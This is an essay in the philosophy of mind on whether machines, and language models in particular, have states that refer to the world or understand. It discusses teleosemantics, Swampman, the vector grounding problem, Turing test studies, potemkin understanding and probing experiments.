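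The three kinds of reader also lead to different conclusions about frogs. According to research that Papineau cites, a frog has no central system in which belief-like states serve desires. It catches prey, goes round obstacles and jumps away from threats through separate channels, and damage to one can leave the others working. So by Mellor's standard a frog seems to have no beliefs, and its visual signals represent nothing because they can't have evolved to produce beliefs. For Millikan, they represent food. On theories of phenomenal intentionality, the answer depends on whether frogs have conscious experiences. It seems strange to deny that a frog can mistake a pellet for food just because it has no desires, which is a good reason to prefer the consumer account of representation in general.

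### Swampman

Teleosemantic theories like Millikan's have the odd consequence that a perfect copy of a person could have brain states that aren't about anything. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys his body as he stands nearby and, by pure coincidence, rearranges other matter into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to go on with his philosophy. Nothing selected Swampman's brain states to do anything, so on these theories they have no functions and therefore no content. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* presents the opposing intuition that they do have content and that any theory denying this is mistaken.

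Millikan had already accepted this consequence in her 1984 book. Allen's *Intentionality* (2001) reports her view that a random duplicate of a human being might be conscious but would at first have no beliefs or desires. Her supporters can point out that they want to discover what representation is, as chemists discovered what water is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water could turn out to be something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this approach, everyday skill at recognising thoughts doesn't make anyone an expert on their nature.

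That is a fair defence against bare intuition, but it leaves a problem about explanation. Allen remarks that he would be just as likely to end his sentence with a full stop if he had come into existence by accident two seconds ago. We can predict that Swampman will go to the tap when he is thirsty by saying that he believes there is water there, just as we would for Davidson. History explains how Davidson came to have a brain that works so well, but it doesn't affect what either of them will do next. The case is also less extreme than it looks, because several supporters of teleosemantics allow learning to create functions. Swampman would presumably start to have contentful states once he had learned from a few of his own successes and failures.

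If Swampman is conscious, a theory of phenomenal intentionality gives him contentful experiences from the beginning. Mellor's position is more awkward. By Mellor's standard, Swampman has beliefs, because his states combine to make him act just as Davidson's did. But Swampman's retinas don't represent the light that falls on them, because nobody made them and they didn't evolve. So Davidson may have seen by computation while his copy, whose eyes and brain are physically the same, does not.

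### Whether a machine could be the reader

If the reader has to be a believer with desires, critics of machine understanding need the premise that no machine has states that combine to cause action as beliefs and desires do. Mellor's definition gives them little help, because it doesn't mention materials and SHRDLU's facts and goals already combined in a simple way. SHRDLU had no senses and very few attitudes, but those are shortcomings of one program. The critics would do better to say that SHRDLU's goals were not its own, which is the limit Boden drew.

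Dennett suggests that people find it hard to believe a computer could care about anything partly because no part of the machine ever risks going without. Engineers give every circuit all the power it needs, and a scheduler shares out processing time. He now thinks neurons are different, because they compete for energy, raw materials and influence in the brain. He sees no reason why silicon couldn't support caring if a machine's parts had something to gain or lose. But competition among the parts can't be enough, because the bacteria in a pot of yoghurt compete for food and the yoghurt doesn't care about anything.

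If the reader has to be a conscious subject, the critics must assume that no machine is conscious. Theories of phenomenal intentionality don't support that assumption, since they concern how consciousness contributes to representation, not which things are conscious. Even Searle and Lerchner allow that an artefact might be conscious because of its physical make-up. A supporter of phenomenal intentionality could therefore think that some future machine will understand, or that none will, without changing her view of what understanding is.

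If any mechanism that uses a state can be its reader, a critic of machine understanding has to hold that a machine's functions always come from somebody's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such functions can't be the source of meaning because the designer's intentions are already about things. Dennett's coin machine, for example, detects quarter-balboas only because its owners want it to. But suppose a cleaning robot adjusts its own connections after every fall until one internal state reliably stops it at the top of a staircase. The robot kept that state because it correlated with stairs, and no programmer chose it to stand for them. A programmer did decide that falls were bad, but farmers also decided which dogs to breed for herding, and we don't conclude that a sheepdog's perception of sheep gets its meaning from the farmer.

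So the premise is probably false for machines that learn, and a machine could qualify as a consumer more easily than as a believer or a conscious subject. But this doesn't support the sufficiency claim. Suppose a random process filled a second robot's memory with the same numbers. Both robots would run the same program, but on teleosemantic theories only the first would represent stairs, because only its states would have a history of selection. On these theories, then, running the right program can't be enough.

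A system can also be a consumer of representations without understanding them. Allen points out that when antelope browse on an African acacia, it releases ethylene, and acacias downwind respond by making their leaves more poisonous. The gas meets Millikan's conditions for being about the antelope, but presumably no tree understands anything. He therefore considers the stricter test of whether a system can distinguish how things seem to it from how they are. A thermostat can't distinguish tension in its coil caused by the temperature from tension caused by somebody bending it. Vervet monkeys may do better. Males behaved less aggressively towards an infant when they could see its mother watching through a window. After a few experiences with a one-way mirror, which hid her while she watched, they spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant. Allen calls the evidence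 anecdotal, but it suggests that they had come to distrust what they saw.

Searle demanded some awareness of the link between a symbol and what it stands for, and Allen thinks that abilities such as detecting one's own errors could make this demand testable. Someone who takes awareness to mean conscious experience would not accept such a test. But a machine that checked its camera against its sense of touch, and stopped relying on whichever was wrong, would treat its own states as possibly wrong about the world, which an acacia does not do.

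## Whether language models' internal states refer to the world

The cleaning robot's state came to stand for stairs because the robot had fallen down some. A language model can write "mind the stairs" without ever having encountered any. Its training history consists of text, so a theory that ties a state's content to its history has to explain how training on text could make the model's states refer to stairs.

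A language model splits text into tokens, words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. It then repeatedly adjusts each vector using the others, so the vector for "bank" ends up different after "river" than after "savings". It uses the resulting vectors to calculate a probability for each possible next token. In *pre-training*, software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its calculations, to make that token more probable. After training on hundreds of billions of words, the model gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. In *post-training*, developers train the model on examples of good responses to instructions, and on pairs of responses that people have compared for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy.

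In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, first circulated in 2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière revive Harnad's question for language models. They ask how a model's vectors could be about anything unless somebody interprets them, given that the model transforms them only according to their numerical values. They argue that the vectors can be about things without being interpreted, even in a model that has received only text.

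### An octopus on the telegraph line

The intuition they want to overcome comes from a 2020 thought experiment by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. Then it cuts the cable and begins answering both castaways. Its answers make sense to them, but it does not know that one of its signals stands for coconuts.

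Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop that assumption, because current models often answer such questions plausibly. Like Searle, they suppose the performance is perfect and ask whether there is any meaning behind it.

A photocopied letter means what its writer meant, so a photocopier doesn't raise this problem. But language models produce sentences that nobody has written or thought before, and we can't explain what those sentences mean by pointing to their author.

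### Five kinds of grounding

People who say that a model's words are "ungrounded" may have different complaints in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations used in perceiving or moving | "Dog" and a mental image of a dog |
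| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Both take "dog" to mean the same thing |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Dog" and a database entry about dogs |

They think only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds connect representations to further representations, without explaining how any of them connects to things in the world. If a mental image of a dog gives the word "dog" its meaning, for example, we still have to explain what makes it an image of a dog. They make an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences these words allow.

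They classify Harnad's solution as sensorimotor grounding and reject it for this reason. That is a little unfair, because his robot also had a causal link to horses and learned from its mistakes about them. But their argument shows that the causal link and the learning are what matter, and that storing pictures alongside words would not be enough.

### How text could carry information about the world

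Their conditions for referential grounding come from teleosemantics. An internal state refers to something if:

1. it carries information about that thing through some causal chain, as smoke carries information about fire; and
2. a process of selection, such as evolution or learning, has given it the function of carrying that information.

The second condition allows a state to be wrong, as the frog's signal is when it responds to a pellet.

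Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to meet. People who live in the world write the training text, and the world affects what they write. For example, people tend to recount events in the order they happened, as Caesar did in "veni, vidi, vici". The model is connected to the world through these writers, but much of our own connection to the world also depends on other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because others have told them about it.

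Someone who learns about uranium from a book has already handled metal and felt heat, and can use that experience to understand the book, so the comparison doesn't establish that a system could learn *every* word second-hand. In a blog post about the final version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that depending entirely on second-hand links to the world makes language models substantially different from animals. They therefore have to show that a chain of testimony can carry information to a system that has no experience of its own.

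### What training selects for

The second condition is harder to meet, because pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training to argue that models can meet it. Suppose many people online call Sydney the capital of Australia, so a pre-trained model sometimes does too. Developers then ask judges to compare pairs of answers purely for accuracy. The judges prefer answers that name Canberra, and the developers adjust the model to make those answers more probable. If training preserves an internal state because the state carries information about which city is the capital, carrying that information becomes its function, and whether it performs that function depends on which city really is the capital.

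But judges can only reward answers they believe are correct. If they all thought Sydney was Australia's capital, the same procedure would favour Sydney. A model that agrees with mistaken judges still gets its reward, whereas a frog that swallows a pellet gets no nourishment, whatever anyone believes. So the model's internal state might represent what the judges believe about the capital rather than the capital itself. While the judges are right, the state carries information about both, and its history may not be enough to determine which one it represents. The frog's signal was ambiguous in a similar way. The problem is less serious where developers can test answers automatically, for example by running a program the model has written.

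The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod raised a different objection in 2024. Pre-training accounts for most of what makes language models impressive, so he found it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether they have any states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have meaning are separate questions, since quite simple animals have meaningful states. That answers the objection, but it also means that two models could write almost equally good answers while only one referred to anything.

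They suggest more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorising the descriptions. For instance, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed states that track the positions of the pieces. But Othello has fixed rules and a small board, and they expect such states to develop only in limited domains.

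### Why a camera may not help

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies that training a model on images or connecting it to a robot may not make its states refer to the world, which would surprise defenders of the robot reply. CLIP learned to match photographs with captions, but its training rewarded it only for correct matches, so they doubt that its states acquired the function of representing anything beyond those matches. In a robot called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps and a separate system carries them out. Nobody adjusts the language model when the robot succeeds or fails, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think that connecting it to the robot did not extend what its states refer to.

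The case is different if the robot's successes and failures change the model. Their blog post mentions newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that train on images, language and movements together. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that achieve its goals. This is closer to the cleaning robot on the stairs and depends less on a judge's opinion of a sentence.

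### Whether the connection is borrowed

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that the problem remains unsolved because teleosemantics doesn't apply to language models the way it does to frogs. Frogs whose visual states didn't help them catch flies starved. Training selects a model's states for producing suitable language, and only the people who write the text and judge the answers have contact with the world. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world derives from theirs.

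He adds that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". When the fly goes away, the frog's detector stops responding. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's parameters, but putting one out changes nothing in the model. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of words such as "heavy" and "outside" soon changes to suit life there, but the model keeps suggesting stepping outside for fresh air until text by settlers enters its training data.

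Cojocariu's example is more persuasive about how models fall out of date than about reference. I can think about Napoleon without his being nearby, and a letter from a friend on Earth might contain the same deadly suggestion without its words losing their meaning. The settlers also wouldn't have to wait for new training data. They could tell the model where they are, and a current model would ordinarily take that into account. But its correction would still depend on what somebody told it, whereas the settlers could find out for themselves that the air was thin.

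The objection that language models only borrow their connection to the world from people is stronger, but a state can still have a connection that it borrowed. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state got its meaning from whether it has any when nobody is interpreting it. A child learns the word "uranium" from a teacher, and afterwards her thoughts are about uranium without the teacher's help. Cojocariu could reply that the child already knew a world to which she could connect the word.

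Cojocariu develops this reply in his own theory, which holds that a child has a connection with cats before she learns any words, because she has met cats, touched them and cared about what they did. She first uses the word "cat" as a label within that experience, then uses it in general statements such as "cats are mammals", and finally learns to move between the two uses. A language model has only the use in general statements, and Cojocariu thinks no amount of it can supply the missing stages. He thinks adding a camera wouldn't help either, because the connection has to be learned through a series of encounters that matter to the learner.

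This may be right about how children learn, but it doesn't show that reference can't arise in other ways. His theory also defines grounding as partly a matter of experience, so it rules out a text-only model from the start. That conclusion would be more convincing for understanding than for reference, because the frog that teleosemantics uses as its main example can refer to flies whether or not anything matters to it the way cats matter to a child.

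### Reference that depends on the conversation

Other philosophers start from the words a model outputs rather than its internal states. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue, as Rhee reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), that the text a model learns from consists of words with a history of use rather than bare shapes. On a theory of names that goes back to Saul Kripke, someone who has heard of the mathematician Peano but knows almost nothing about him can still refer to him, because her use of the name belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to him. If a model's output can belong to the same chain, its word "Peano" refers to him too.

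This makes it fairly easy for a model's output to refer, but it explains little about what happens inside the model. Rhee, a physicist, accepts that reference can pass from speaker to speaker, but thinks the debate has relied too much on the idea that a single word attaches to a single thing. "Paris" can name the French capital or a town in Texas, and even when it names the capital, a question about the Louvre and a report of the 2015 attacks require different knowledge. Rhee says that speakers refer by means of a *referential profile*, which includes their ability to identify the thing again, distinguish it from others, draw inferences, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Students in a physics lesson may picture different things and still follow the same explanation, because their profiles overlap enough.

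On this view, the profile would be spread across many of a model's parameters and states, and the model adjusts its vectors to the context, so it is a mistake to look for one vector that stands for Paris. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, inherited from human language, but that they don't refer or understand as people do.

Rhee describes what a model has to do with a word better than the hook metaphor does, but profiles can't replace the causal chain. If a second planet had a city that matched everything anyone on Earth has written about Paris, the profile of a model trained on Earth's texts would fit both cities equally well. Only the model's history would make its states about Paris rather than the other city. Coelho Mollo and Millière could therefore accept most of what Rhee says and apply their conditions to patterns of states instead of single vectors.

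### Whether the meaning comes from the people around the model

Wolfgang Stegemann raises a more radical objection in a comment on the blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière. He argues that all the meaning comes from the people who write the training text, set the goals of training and interpret the results. He notes that a thermometer's reading also varies with the temperature, and argues that making the causes more complicated wouldn't give the thermometer understanding. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide it successfully.

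The authors did not reply to either comment, but their account suggests answers. They can allow that a controller's states represent something simple, such as a temperature, because they don't think representing takes much intelligence. The people around the model caused its states to have certain functions, but that doesn't mean they have to keep interpreting those states. Stegemann's deeper claim is that no causal description could capture what it is for a state to be about something. He doesn't argue for this, and Kryszak himself asks how the chemicals in our brains acquire meaning.

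When a model writes an ambiguous sentence and its user settles on one reading, that reading may come entirely from the user. But we can't infer from this whether the internal states that produced the sentence were already about something. Similarly, a historian can misread a letter by Napoleon, but his thoughts about Moscow don't depend on her reading.

### Meaning as a place in a network

The cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning lies largely in how a system's internal states relate to one another, so a language model's states could be meaningful even if it remained unsettled whether they refer to anything. This is a version of *conceptual role* theory, which holds that the meaning of "bachelor" depends on its connections with "unmarried", "man" and "wedding", and that the meaning of "larger" depends on the comparisons it lets us make.

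The theory has an advantage in explaining words that refer to nothing, such as "unicorn" and "phoenix". These words differ in meaning, and an obvious explanation is that we draw different conclusions from them. Language models are also good candidates for having states with such roles in inference. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that vectors can capture complicated similarities between words, and that some of these similarities plausibly reflect the structure of concepts or the inferences people draw.

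But they don't think this solves the grounding problem. If every word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, we face the same problem as with the Chinese dictionary, and the same pattern of relations could in principle fit more than one subject. Piantadosi and Hill's supporters could reply that it would be extremely hard to find a second subject that fitted everything a model has learned about food, weather, marriage and stairs, just as Dennett's improved thermostat had only one plausible interpretation left. But the city on the other planet would fit as well as Paris does, so relations within the model can't explain why its states are about Paris.

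That is an objection to conceptual role as a complete theory of meaning, but it leaves room for a mixed theory in which a state's causal history determines what it is about and its role determines how the system conceives of that thing. Rhee brings the two even closer together, since the relations between words in a model are traces of how people have used those words to talk about the world. The role may matter more for understanding. A person who knew only that "Peano" named somebody would refer to him when she used the name, but she would hardly understand a book about his work.

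### What reference leaves out

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand. They set the question aside in earlier versions of the paper, and in the 2026 blog post they write that having states with content doesn't entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. For example, some cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

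*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what has been gained if reference isn't evidence of understanding, and whether models might be just as successful without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière must answer yes to the second question. They adapt the Swampman story by imagining an untrained model whose random starting values exactly match those of a trained one. The two models would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states would refer to nothing, because it has no history. Reference therefore can't be what makes any particular answer good. It helps explain how a model that gives good answers came to exist, and it provides a standard by which the model's states can be wrong.

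They also consider a model that reaches the same values through pre-training alone. Its states would refer only where pre-training had given them the right functions, so they might refer to fewer things than the states of the fully trained model. Like the case of the two cleaning robots, this case counts against the sufficiency claim if understanding requires reference.

A model's internal states may also differ from its words in what they refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models represent features of the world that don't correspond to human concepts, because models are rewarded for very different things than people are. Suppose a model writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia because an internal state tracks which claims reference books agree on. "Canberra" would still name the city, because the word is in public use, and a reader could still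 learn a fact about Australia. But the internal state would be about reference books. To say that the model understood its sentence, we would need reason to think that its states were also about Canberra, and that it could use them for more than producing that sentence, such as noticing the mistake in a travel plan that sends a diplomat to the federal parliament in Sydney.

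## What evidence could count for or against understanding

Researchers can easily test whether a language model notices the mistake in the diplomat's travel plan. If it does, that is some evidence that it can use what it has stored about Canberra. But the reply alone doesn't show whether the model checked the plan against other information about Australia or repeated a correction that is common in its training text. Researchers can try to find out by asking less familiar questions, examining the model's internal states, or looking into its training. How much each kind of evidence counts depends on what one thinks understanding is.

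### Passing as a person

Turing's test is the best-known test of performance, and language models now pass some versions of it. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that three systems had pass rates of at least 50 per cent with suitable prompts. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes decided which was the person. According to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers ran the experiment with 126 students and then with 158 people recruited online. The programs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and fills in stock replies.

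The results depended heavily on the instructions. One prompt told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test, while another told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 per cent of its rounds with this persona and 36 per cent without it. For LLaMa, the figures were 56 and 38 per cent. Interrogators picked ELIZA in 23 per cent of its rounds and GPT-4o in 21 per cent. In a repeat with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes of conversation, they picked GPT-5 in 59 per cent, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

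These scores are a poor measure of understanding. The interrogators mostly made small talk, and they took typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a person, so a model could do better by hiding what it knew. The persona didn't change the model's parameters. If the scores measured understanding, a description of a slangy young person would have doubled GPT-4.5's understanding. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

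The experiment still refutes the prediction that no machine would ever converse well enough to pass. A model has to answer unforeseen remarks to keep up a character for fifteen minutes, and ELIZA's low scores suggest that the interrogators wouldn't believe just anything. But the results don't bear on the hollow-shell objection, which Haugeland distinguished from that prediction.

Other versions of the test confirm that results depend heavily on the setting. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed in Finland, and attributes such outcomes partly to the prompt and to how well participants know what AI systems can do. Machines have done worse in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes an experiment in which human judges correctly classified 72.8 per cent of spoken dialogues, and 83.6 per cent of those between a person and a machine. But judges could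 recognise a machine by an unnatural voice, whether or not it had understood the question.

A program can also act as the judge. Stuart Watt proposed this "inverse" Turing test in 1996 because he thought telling people from machines would draw on an everyday grasp of how minds work. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave various programs 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute rounds and asked which transcript in each pair had a person on both sides. The original interrogators had judged 54.6 per cent of these pairs correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged 77.9 per cent correctly, though it is newer than the models it judged and may have been trained on similar text. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, judged 89.4 per cent correctly.

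GPTZero has no model of anybody's mind. Its accuracy fell to 59 per cent when the program in the transcript was ELIZA, whose text doesn't resemble a language model's, while Opus identified ELIZA every time. Opus's accuracy fell with the persona instead, from 95.8 to 59.0 per cent. So a program can do very well on a test of reasoning about minds without reasoning about minds at all. Before we treat a success as evidence of understanding, we need to know what else could have produced it.

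### Block's machine

Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect conversation could come from a machine with no intelligence. For any time limit, such as an hour of typing, there are only finitely many possible conversations. Suppose programmers could store every one in which one side's replies make sense. When an interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and sends the next line. It could discuss grief or gardening as well as its programmers could, but all it would do is look up their replies. Block concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. (Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had suggested a similar machine in 1956.)

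Nobody could build a table that stores a reply for every possible conversation. Even if conversations were only a hundred words long, with ten choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ of them, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore produce its replies some other way. Lin (2026) makes the same point about training in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Training produces an approximation to how likely each continuation is in a given context, not "a table of canned completions". Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text word for word, though, so it is still worth checking whether a particular answer is a copy.

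Block's argument works even if nobody could build his machine, because he is attacking a definition. If understanding were just the ability to converse sensibly, his machine would understand. His example also causes trouble for a more careful definition, on which understanding consists in how someone would have handled other questions, because the machine would have handled any question that fitted into the hour. Anyone who denies that the machine understands has to object to how it gets its answers.

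Unlike a definition, evidence doesn't have to hold in every possible case. Smoke is good evidence of fire, even though a theatre machine can produce it. Conversation used to be excellent evidence of thought, because in practice only people could keep it up. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall that Descartes thought the only reliable outward sign of thought was people's ability to find suitable words in endlessly varied circumstances. They think language models have disrupted the connection between this ability and thought. They use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind a text that isn't sufficient evidence of one, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that some of these attributions may be correct, and recommend asking about each capacity separately.

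### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers trust exams even though an exam asks only a few of the possible questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that they can do so because people misunderstand things in a limited number of systematic ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

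They make this precise by taking X to be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An "interpretation" of the concept is then a function

f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. (This is a new use of the word, since f records only how somebody sorts the strings.) Let f* be the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings S such that, for every interpretation f that a human might have,

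if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

When a person can define a concept clearly, that is often good evidence that they understand it. The same test is valid for a model only if the model can't misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't. Researchers use the term "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages, for a model that passes such a test but still gets the concept wrong. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote a line that didn't rhyme as the scheme required. When asked, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

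To measure how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly:

| Task | Failure rate across the models |
|---|---|
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it | 40% |
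| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 on a scale where 1 is guessing, or about 28% wrong answers |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a suitable example 23 per cent of the time, and Qwen2-VL failed 62 per cent of the time.

These failures might mean that the models had learned slightly different concepts and applied them consistently. To check, the researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which it had produced. They scored the disagreements on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means as many as guessing would produce. The average was 0.22. Some models were quite inconsistent about concepts they could define (GPT-4o scored 0.64), while others were nearly always consistent (OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03).

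In a further test, the models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had got right, answered them, and graded their own answers. If a model rejects its own answer, it has made a mistake in answering or grading. The average failure rate was 0.62, again on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from guessing.

The study's weak point is its comparison with people. It presents some mistakes as ones that nobody who understood the concept would make, but it didn't test a group of people who could define the concepts on the same tasks. Students who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree with an expert about whether a Reddit post is an instance of it. The rhyme example is more convincing, because a person who saw that her line didn't rhyme would normally change it.

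The seven models also date from 2024 and January 2025, so the rates aren't evidence about the models of late 2026. But the argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates. Even if a newer model made far fewer mistakes, we couldn't infer from its good exam results how it handles the concept elsewhere unless its remaining mistakes resembled ours. Adding questions doesn't automatically solve the problem. When the researchers required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, they could predict a model's later answers only modestly better.

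GPT-4o's rhyme also bears on Allen's suggestion that a system which understands should be able to detect its own errors. The model could detect this one but didn't use that ability while writing. A developer could add a step in which the model checks each draft and rewrites the lines that fail. The combined system would then do what neither step does alone, and a supporter of the systems reply would say we should test the combined system.

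### Reading a state and changing it

Block's example gives us a reason to look inside a machine. An early experiment did this with the network that learned to predict Othello moves from lists of moves. In Othello, two players place discs on a board and turn over each other's. The network had received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Researchers trained a second program, called a *probe*, to work out the colour of the disc on each square from the network's internal numbers, and it did so quite accurately.

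Decoding the board position from the network didn't show that the network used a record of it. People can tell a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't use that information. Because the moves in a game determine where every disc is, a sufficiently powerful probe could also calculate the position from a network that had stored only the list of moves. Decoding a state therefore shows only that researchers can get the information from the network.

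To find out whether the network used the state, the researchers changed the internal numbers so that the probe's reading gave a different colour for one square, and left the list of moves as it was. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is much better evidence, because it shows that later parts of the network used the state to make predictions, and so were what Millikan calls its consumer.

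To show what a state represents by altering it, a researcher has to say beforehand what the system will do if the state stands for a certain thing, and then get that result. Just any change in behaviour isn't enough. Hitting a television changes the picture, but that doesn't show that we have hit the part that represents the newsreader. The researcher should also check that equally large changes to other states don't have the same effect.

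An experiment like this could reveal that Block's machine relies on a table of replies. Changing one entry in the table would change one reply in one conversation and leave the rest the same. If a model instead uses a single record of Australia's capital to answer questions about embassies, flights and school quizzes, changing that record should change all of those answers in related ways. People who deny that the table understands can point to this difference, since nothing in the table does the job of a belief about Canberra.

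Altering a state shows that the system uses it, but may leave open what the state is about. Changing a state that tracks which city reference books name as the capital will affect the same answers as changing one that tracks the capital itself. To distinguish them, a researcher could tell the model a detailed story in which parliament has moved and the reference books are out of date, then check whether the state matches parliament's new location or the books. That might rule out one interpretation, but others would remain, as with Dennett's coin machine. Harnad would add that the altered state is just another uninterpreted symbol. His objection has some force against the Othello network, which was trained only on lists of moves. But that network's internal state affects its predictions without anyone having to interpret it.

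A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence too, because the network may store the information in a form the probe can't read. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) therefore proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to find the relevant state. The paper asks whether a large model has learned a "world model", meaning the states and rules behind its data. The researchers choose a possible world model and construct many small artificial datasets consistent with it. They then fit the large model to each dataset separately and compare how it extrapolates. If the large model has learned the chosen world model, it should favour extrapolations that respect that world model's states.

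In Othello, for example, different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Suppose we use a few examples to teach a network a new task, such as judging which player is ahead. If it has learned to use a representation of the board, it should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same position with the same player to move. A network that gives different answers may still predict legal moves very well, perhaps by relying on patterns in the lists of moves. Likewise, a network could predict the paths of planets accurately from regularities in each orbit, yet give nonsensical answers about the forces between them.

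This test comes close to the everyday idea that someone who understands a subject can apply it in new situations. But a failure has to be interpreted carefully, because the network may have learned a different structure that is just as good, or fitting it to the new data may have disrupted what it had already learned.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz look for signs of understanding in a model's mechanisms. They cite a suggestion that such models may be just a "bag of heuristics" and a study of how the models add. Two networks might both answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59, the first because it has memorised many sums. In the second, one part estimates that the total is in the nineties, while another computes from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. If we interfere with the part of the second network that finds the last digit,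 its answers should be about the right size but have the wrong ending. That result would support the view that the network calculates the sum, and we could expect it to get new sums right.

Finding that a network adds by a general method rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show that the network understands addition, because a shopkeeper's abacus also adds by a general method. The evidence for understanding would be stronger if the same internal states also helped the network to detect an absurd bill, work out how to share a cake and explain why the order of the numbers doesn't matter when adding.

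### Training, action and needs

A system's history can matter even when its behaviour and internal organisation are known. On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on why training preserved it, and the best evidence of that is a record of the model's training inputs and which of its answers were rewarded. Such records could help assess whether a model's states represent the facts or what its judges believe.

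Suppose a group of judges wrongly believes that a certain computer command deletes a file. Developers train one copy of a model on the judges' verdicts and another on what happens when a computer runs the command. The first copy should learn the judges' mistake, and the second should learn what the command does. If the copies give the same answers about every other command, someone who saw only those answers would need further evidence, such as the training records, to tell that the copies had learned from different sources.

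Systems that act can get corrections from their surroundings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do. It describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, passes its requests to other tools and returns the results. An agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and repair the fault without anyone having to judge whether its first attempt sounded right.

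If Cojocariu's model on Mars had access to a pressure gauge, it could learn that the air was thin without waiting for the settlers to tell it.

But the adaptation may not last. Lin notes that a model's parameters don't change while people are using it. What the agent learned from the gauge stays in the text of the current task or in some external store, and the agent loses it unless the harness supplies it again. If developers train the model further on its successes and failures, its lasting internal states could acquire functions that depend on the air. Self-correction during a task doesn't show that this has happened.

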